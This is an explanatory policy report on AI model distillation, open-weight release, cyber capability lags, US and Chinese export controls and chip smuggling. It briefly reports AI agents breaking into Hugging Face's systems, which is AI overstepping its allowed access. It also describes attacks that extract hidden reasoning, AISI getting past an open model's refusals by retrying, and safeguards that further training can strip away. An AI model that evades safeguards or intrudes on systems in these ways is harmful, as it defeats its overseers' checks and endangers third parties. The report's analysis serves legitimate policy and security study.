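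Controls that only reduce the volume of copying may not do much to limit what a competitor gains. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would still have outnumbered DeepSeek's examples. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because many of Alibaba's exchanges were probably single steps in longer tasks. Still, a provider may have to stop nearly all of a campaign, or make the answers less useful for training.

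### What the student learns

Copying used to be less effective. *DistillGuard* (2026) mentions 2023 projects, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, that cheaply trained small models on the answers of proprietary ones. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such models picked up ChatGPT's style but remained much weaker on facts.

Students that also learn from the teacher's reasoning do much better. Epoch AI compares R1 with the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. A student with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 62% against R1's 72%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. These students seem to have learned more than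 memorised solutions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the reasoning of distilled models and finds steps typical of the teacher even on problems that were not in the training data.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so on this estimate distillation narrows the gap considerably without closing it. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill.

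Copied behaviour also tends to break down over long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes. A small mistake can put the student in a situation that none of the teacher's examples covered. If one wrong step ruins a 100-step task, a teacher that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish it 90% of the time, but a student that gets 99% right will finish it only 37% of the time.

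Developers train models for long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. The Zyphra essay argues that copied answers only give this process a good start. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without that start, and the training worked, though less efficiently. Lambert also thinks copied answers contribute a shrinking share of a model's final performance. He expects them to help most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

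The teacher can help with reinforcement learning in other ways, though. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop practice tasks for its models' reinforcement learning and to research model design. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, although Interconnects considers the 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. Someone who uses Claude for engineering work doesn't need its hidden reasoning, so only keeping them off the model will stop them, and defences against distillation won't.

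The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, so a provider that guards its strongest model may not deny rivals the one they would learn most from. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites research in which small models struggled to learn from the reasoning of stronger ones. Lambert reports that the developers of two leading open datasets had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers and often found that a smaller model taught better.

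Distillation may also spread dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges barely covered those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with both. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

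### Changing the answer

Defences that change a model's responses work no matter who holds the account, and they mainly protect the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measures how much the reasoning matters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small Qwen model scored 74.9% after training on the teacher model's full reasoning, 13.6% after training on reasoning rewritten to be hard to learn from, and 6.1% after training on the final answers alone. The gap between full reasoning and final answers is probably smaller in practice, because a customer who asks for code or an explanation gets much more than a number.

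OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how the company tries to protect its models' reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those that saw summaries. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

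If each attempt cost 14 cents and succeeded or failed independently of the others, a stolen piece of reasoning would have cost about 27 cents from the older model and $72 from the newer one. Collecting 800,000 pieces would have cost $58 million instead of roughly $200,000. Banning an individual account could not raise the price that much. But OpenAI ran the test itself and chose the attacks, and a single new method that usually works could bring the price back down.

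Hiding a model's full reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning and need it to see why an automated process went wrong. Suppose a company's coding agent is about to delete a database because it has mistaken it for a test copy. The full reasoning might reveal the mistake in time, but a summary might omit it. Researchers also lose a source of data. According to Interconnects, early work on reasoning models built on Gemini's visible reasoning before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

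Summaries also hinder legitimate distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling it a "vital part" of creating open models.

Researchers are looking for defences that do less harm to honest customers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting the reasoning so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) disrupts only the sentences that matter most to the teacher model's reasoning, after finding that a student model learns to concentrate on the same sentences as its teacher. *DistillGuard* warns that providers have had no sound way to judge whether altering answers hurts distillers enough to justify the harm to everyone else.

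To protect some skills, Anthropic usually has a weaker Claude model answer the biology and cybersecurity questions that Fable 5.2's safeguards flag. Safeguards like these frustrated Zhipu, but they also affect legitimate biologists and security workers, who have to apply for an exemption. Fable 5's original biology safeguards evidently flagged too many harmless questions, since Anthropic later adjusted them to substantially reduce false alarms.

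All these defences are limited because the customer must still get a useful answer. A coding agent must show the files it changes and the commands it runs, which are much of what a rival would want to copy. A rival can also replace withheld reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) finds that student models can learn well from new reasoning written by another model.

### How much of China's progress it explains

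Distillation is now routine in China. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a November 17 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

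Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, though its documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that China has used or considered using distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. A small specialised model could be valuable for such work even if it is far less capable than the best models.

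The documents are better evidence of how common distillation is than of how much it has helped China's leading models. Researchers publish only some of what they do, and a few thousand answers from o1 is a tiny number compared with the scale of the campaigns Anthropic describes. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. All three were anonymous and clearly not neutral. In February, Anthropic claimed less than the official did, saying that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

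The Chinese Commerce Ministry's blanket denial is hard to reconcile with the published papers. Alibaba and the university did not respond to Reuters. In private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The disagreement is strongest over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic. But The Information quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of the model-ranking company Arena, who saw K3's first place on an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, as a sign that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models".

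A model that outperforms another may still have been trained on its answers. According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3, but Moonshot could have learned from older models. OpenAI has also accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the connection to Moonshot.

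Some developers may depend on copying more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, whereas large technology groups can get data from their other businesses and would suffer less from a crackdown. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the biggest campaign it has detected to Alibaba, so having plenty of data evidently doesn't stop a company from distilling. Alibaba might still cope better than Moonshot with losing access.

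### The delay at Z.ai

The best evidence that blocking can slow a rival is the reported delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters it was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment for the Reuters report, which The Business Times carried on November 26.

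The stated cause rests on a single anonymous source, and "partly" could mean two days or two months. Someone close to Z.ai might also rather blame American safeguards than the company's own mistakes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, and developers often need longer than they expect for a jump of that size.

Limits on chips make it harder to tell what caused the delay. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect only on November 19, too late to explain much of a delay to a model due that month. But years of earlier export controls had already left Z.ai short of chips. The source who blamed the safeguards said the new rule could now push the release into early 2027 or later, so any further delay will be even weaker evidence about the effect of distillation. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it says matches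 models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the delay has set Z.ai back less than the missed date suggests.

Moonshot's behaviour is more informative. Citing the same Reuters report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. This again comes from an anonymous source, but if it is true, OpenAI and Anthropic had made copying hard enough that Moonshot looked elsewhere, and Moonshot valued copied answers enough to keep collecting them. Google's and Meta's latest models were reportedly attractive substitutes, so Moonshot may not have lost much time.

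## Models that can be downloaded

Unlike Claude, Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not require an account. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented chips. Requests to those copies never reach Moonshot, so the company cannot check users' locations or monitor their traffic.

Moonshot can't take the weights back either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people can keep copies on private systems and pass them on. They also don't have to run the classifiers that a provider puts around a hosted model. A developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with more training. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals without retraining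 the model, by trying a few more times.

Blocking access to a closed model therefore denies people only what they can't already get from an open one.

### The lag in months

The usual way to compare open and closed models is to measure how far apart in time they reach the same score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this formula:

lag = release date of the open model − earliest date a closed model scored at least as well

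In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. If OpenAI had completely blocked a company from using GPT-5.4, the company could have downloaded a model about as good 3.4 months later.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had measured a lag of three months in October 2025, but a one-month increase is small for a measure this rough. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 152, with a range of 148 to 159.

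Closed models keep improving too, so a blocked firm stays about four months behind for as long as the lag lasts. The delay hardly matters to a company that uses AI to answer customers' emails, but it could matter a great deal to a rival developer that uses the model to speed up its own research. Some ordinary users evidently care as well, since people in China still pay relays for Claude when they can download GLM-5.2 for free.

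Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so Chinese firms might have them even if nobody published the weights. Open release matters most to people outside China, including those in other countries that American providers don't serve.

The lag could easily change. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, better defences against it might lengthen the lag. Developers could also lengthen it by releasing fewer models for download. Alibaba already offers two of its models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data.

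### Where the lag misleads

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared results on 17 benchmarks. It found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If that explains the difference, blocking access to a closed model may keep its capabilities out of reach for longer than the four-month average suggests.

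The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model at cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

On AISI's set of 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but well behind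 the strongest closed American models.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A lag of six or seven months would have given defenders until October or November to repair their systems before an open model caught up. But AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

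The lag may overstate how much worse an open model is for an attacker, because a closed model that refuses to write an attack is less useful than a slightly weaker one that will. Epoch AI gave the open model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out from the fixes how to attack six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who did this on their own server would have no account that anyone could close.

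But running the largest open models privately is expensive. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Five Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could only just hold them, so a user would probably rent a server with eight. At November's rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, the server would cost about $42,000 a month. A criminal gang or a mid-sized company could afford that, but most students couldn't.

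Most people would instead pay a company that hosts the model for many customers, which can be very cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The host could monitor its customers' accounts, but banning someone wouldn't keep them from the model, because any other company with enough chips can offer it too.

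Someone who wants to avoid both paying for a server and relying on a hosting company has to use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Blocking may therefore delay a person working alone and in private from getting the best models' capabilities by up to a year.

### American controls on weights

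The United States has tried to control model weights, but only those that developers were already keeping private. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

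Anyone sending such weights to any other country would have needed a licence, although companies based in allied countries such as Japan and Germany could qualify for an exception. BIS wanted a worldwide rule because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It also planned to set security conditions for storing weights in riskier places.

The rule required no licence for open weights, which BIS said was consistent with its general practice. It also added no restrictions on apps and APIs. BIS wanted people around the world to keep using the most advanced American models, as long as the weights stayed somewhere secure.

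The category would probably have denied China little. OpenAI and Anthropic did not want to give their weights to a competitor, and a licence requirement does not by itself stop theft. The rule would mainly have affected where American companies could keep copies of their models abroad and how well they had to guard them. This could still have been useful, since a badly protected data centre is an obvious target for theft.

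Companies never had to comply. The rule gave them until May 15, 2025, and that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments, which objected to the whole rule, including its much broader limits on chips. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

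### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the country's best models. The proposed controls are much milder than the limits they discussed.

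The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. The ban would cover AI that generates malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models with more than 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 both exceed that size.

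JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry counts restricted technology as exported if it moves from China to somewhere abroad. Alibaba would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers in Brazil, but not to let that customer use the model through its API or app. A company that installs a model on its own cloud servers abroad would get a licence automatically.

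Publishing a model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, and the controls would not cover anything already public. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register certain transfers before making them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22, so the process seems quick.

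| | American rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Models above 2 trillion parameters, and some others |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence, with exceptions for allies | Licence, automatic in some cases; ban on the most sensitive |
| Publishing weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Use through an API | No new restrictions | Not covered |
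| Outcome | Never enforced; category removed in November 2026 | Comments closed on November 15 |

Both governments thought they could control the transfer of weights, and both let foreigners use the models through an API. They had commercial reasons to do so, because API customers bring in revenue and the developer keeps the technology. The United States has since done nearly the opposite, restricting hosted models in its June order to Anthropic and then giving up its only export category for weights.

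The most important difference is that BIS did not restrict open release, whereas China's draft would make developers apply for permission, which they would get automatically. Beijing would then learn of important releases in advance, and officials could later use the procedure to refuse a release if a model seemed too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

### Whether to restrict open release

The main argument for restricting open release is that nobody can reverse it. If a provider discovers that its hosted model helps people make weapons, it can quickly add a safeguard. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people with bad intentions can keep using the original.

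The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Current American policy hardly addresses this risk. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers some closed models, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open ones.

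Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this claim is overstated.

Many of the other benefits come from the same lack of control. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A company can build a product on one without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's staff do for some of their safety work. Open models are often cheaper too, so closed providers have to compete on price.

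People in blocked countries may benefit most from open models. A student in Tehran who has one doesn't need a relay that might read her code or secretly give her a different model. The more she can do with the open model, the less reason she has to help pay for the relays that distillers also use.

A general ban on open release would mean losing all of this, and a ban by the United States alone would achieve little. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss would disappear, but the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would still be available. Attackers could do almost as much with those, and American developers would lose users to them.

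A narrower restriction is easier to justify. Before publishing a model, a developer could test whether it gives attackers a dangerous ability that no open model already provides. If it does, the developer could withhold the weights while defenders use a hosted version to repair their systems. Withholding a model that adds no such ability would mostly hurt honest users. The tests would need to cover what the model can do without its safeguards, because someone will remove them.

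Even this would work only if Chinese developers did the same. Beijing's draft controls would allow the government to require it, and the malicious software that the government cites as a reason for them threatens both countries. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI in September, but neither is an agreement about which models to publish.

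## Export controls on AI chips

The United States can't recall a Chinese model's weights, but it has more control over the chips that developers need to train the next model, because American companies design nearly all of the best AI chips.

Chips are also much easier to track than accounts. Each AI chip has a serial number and costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, while Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent Claude that many requests in less than two days. A buyer of 10,000 Nvidia B300s has to take delivery of about 1,250 servers and find a building with enough power to run them.

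### How the rules measure a chip

American rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The speed is the theoretical maximum for dense calculations, which do not skip zeros. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

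Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, so its TPP is the same.

Since October 2023, any AI chip for data centres with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs one if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. BIS applies a lighter control to some chips below these thresholds. Without the density test, a company could avoid the licence requirement by selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one.

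### From the first rule to the latest

The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which were about as powerful as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of 2.9, to stay just below the new thresholds. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it runs trained models quite well.

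In November 2023, BIS also began to require a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips would be used, so a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia has needed one since then. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the January 2025 rule that covered model weights moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when the Trump administration shelved that rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS told them that the requirement still applied.

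US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20. Chinese buyers had by then imported nearly $18 billion worth of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume sales. But China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

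The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on January 15. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to such chips, meaning it would normally refuse a licence. It now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, falls just below both limits.

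| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | About 2,400 | Case by case |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | Chinese-made |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | About 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | About 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

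The exporter can sell a chip to China only if the sale doesn't delay any American customer's order and total shipments of that model to China don't exceed half of the exporter's shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must carry out KYC checks on anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS will find it hard to confirm from Washington whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia is checking its customers.

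As of early December 2026, a company in China can buy the weakest AI chips freely, may get an H200 with a licence, and should expect a refusal for a B300. Its subsidiaries abroad should expect a refusal even for an H200, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further rule in November that added a licence requirement for five more countries and restrictions on foreign data centres.

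Few of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have reached China. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but records released by a House committee mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

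By then the main obstacle was China's own import licensing. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after China granted import licences. Each company's allowance is apparently up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. This requirement is difficult to reconcile with an American policy that makes licences hardest to get for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

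### Front companies and dummy servers

Smugglers get around chip controls much as relays get around Anthropic's ban. An eligible buyer places the order, and someone else receives the goods. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that, according to prosecutors, had never sold any property. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes 400 A100s from that case. It also includes a student with six chips and a Chinese appliance company whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the site.

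In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server manufacturer Supermicro, and two others with a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers who shipped them to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the defendants allegedly showed dummy servers to American inspectors. The defence analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that smugglers had used a similar trick, copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, so serial numbers are of little use to inspectors who look only at the label.

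Many of the routes run through third countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a port, but it is hard to explain a sixfold difference that way for such a closely watched product.

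Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may have been another big route around the controls. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or in use elsewhere. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed had a network of owners who may have ties to China.

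The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The New York Times reported this November that Commerce's inquiry had suddenly stopped, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). A week later the two departments called some of the coverage inaccurate and said the Justice Department had taken the lead.

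On December 8 prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and another defendant are fugitives, so no court has tested these allegations.

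The charges do not accuse Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Anthropic could explain relays in much the same way. Unlike Anthropic, however, Nvidia could count what its customer had by comparing the servers at Megaspeed's sites with its sales.

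### How many chips get through

Epoch AI has made the most thorough estimate of smuggling. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Its first method starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

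The smuggling allegations add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that were true and the detection rate were 80%, the total smuggled would also be 280,000. If the detection rate were only 10%, the total would be more than 2.2 million. Epoch AI thinks the rate is probably about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion. It also discounts the biggest cases separately, and gets a central estimate of 530,000.

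Epoch AI's second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers (probably between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

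Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though anything from 20,000 to 800,000 was plausible. Its researchers also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Because Epoch AI also borrowed part of CNAS's method, the agreement among the three estimates is only weak confirmation.

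The December indictment may also affect Epoch AI's April estimate, which counted the Supermicro servers and the missing Megaspeed chips as separate cases. Together the two cases made up almost 90% of the alleged total. If some of the servers the Supermicro defendants diverted were Megaspeed's, Epoch AI may have counted them twice.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2025, roughly 6% of the number Nvidia sold. But those chips supplied about a third of China's total computing power, three times as much as all its legal H20 imports. Export controls can therefore stop most of the trade in chips and still let through enough to matter a great deal to one country.

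Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, whereas relays sell access to Claude at a steep discount. Judged by their effect on price, chip controls have been far more effective than account bans. Smugglers also stand to lose more from a seizure than relays do from a ban, since one server with eight B300s is worth more than $300,000.

Prosecutors have become more active. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement. Arrests could discourage other smugglers, but an arrest often reveals years of earlier shipments, and those chips are usually in China by then.

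### The gap in computing power

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, even counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

Export controls explain only some of this gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would have bought fewer chips in any case. But Nvidia said that China and other restricted places accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rule. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If China could still buy a fifth of them, it would get 4.6 million, about seven times as many as smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end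 of 2025.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. If the leading developers quadruple the computing power behind their models each year, a rival with a seventh as much should be about 17 months behind. The best open models, most of which are Chinese, trail by about four months. Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, such as using better algorithms, distillation or rented chips abroad, or concentrating their chips on a few models. National chip totals are also only a rough guide to what one laboratory can use.

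Besides limiting training, a shortage of chips means a developer can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. This may matter more as companies use thousands of AI agents for research, because every agent needs computing power while it runs.

There are also signs of delay. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its users' requests on Western hardware. A company with free access to Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to train on slower ones unless its government had pressed it to.

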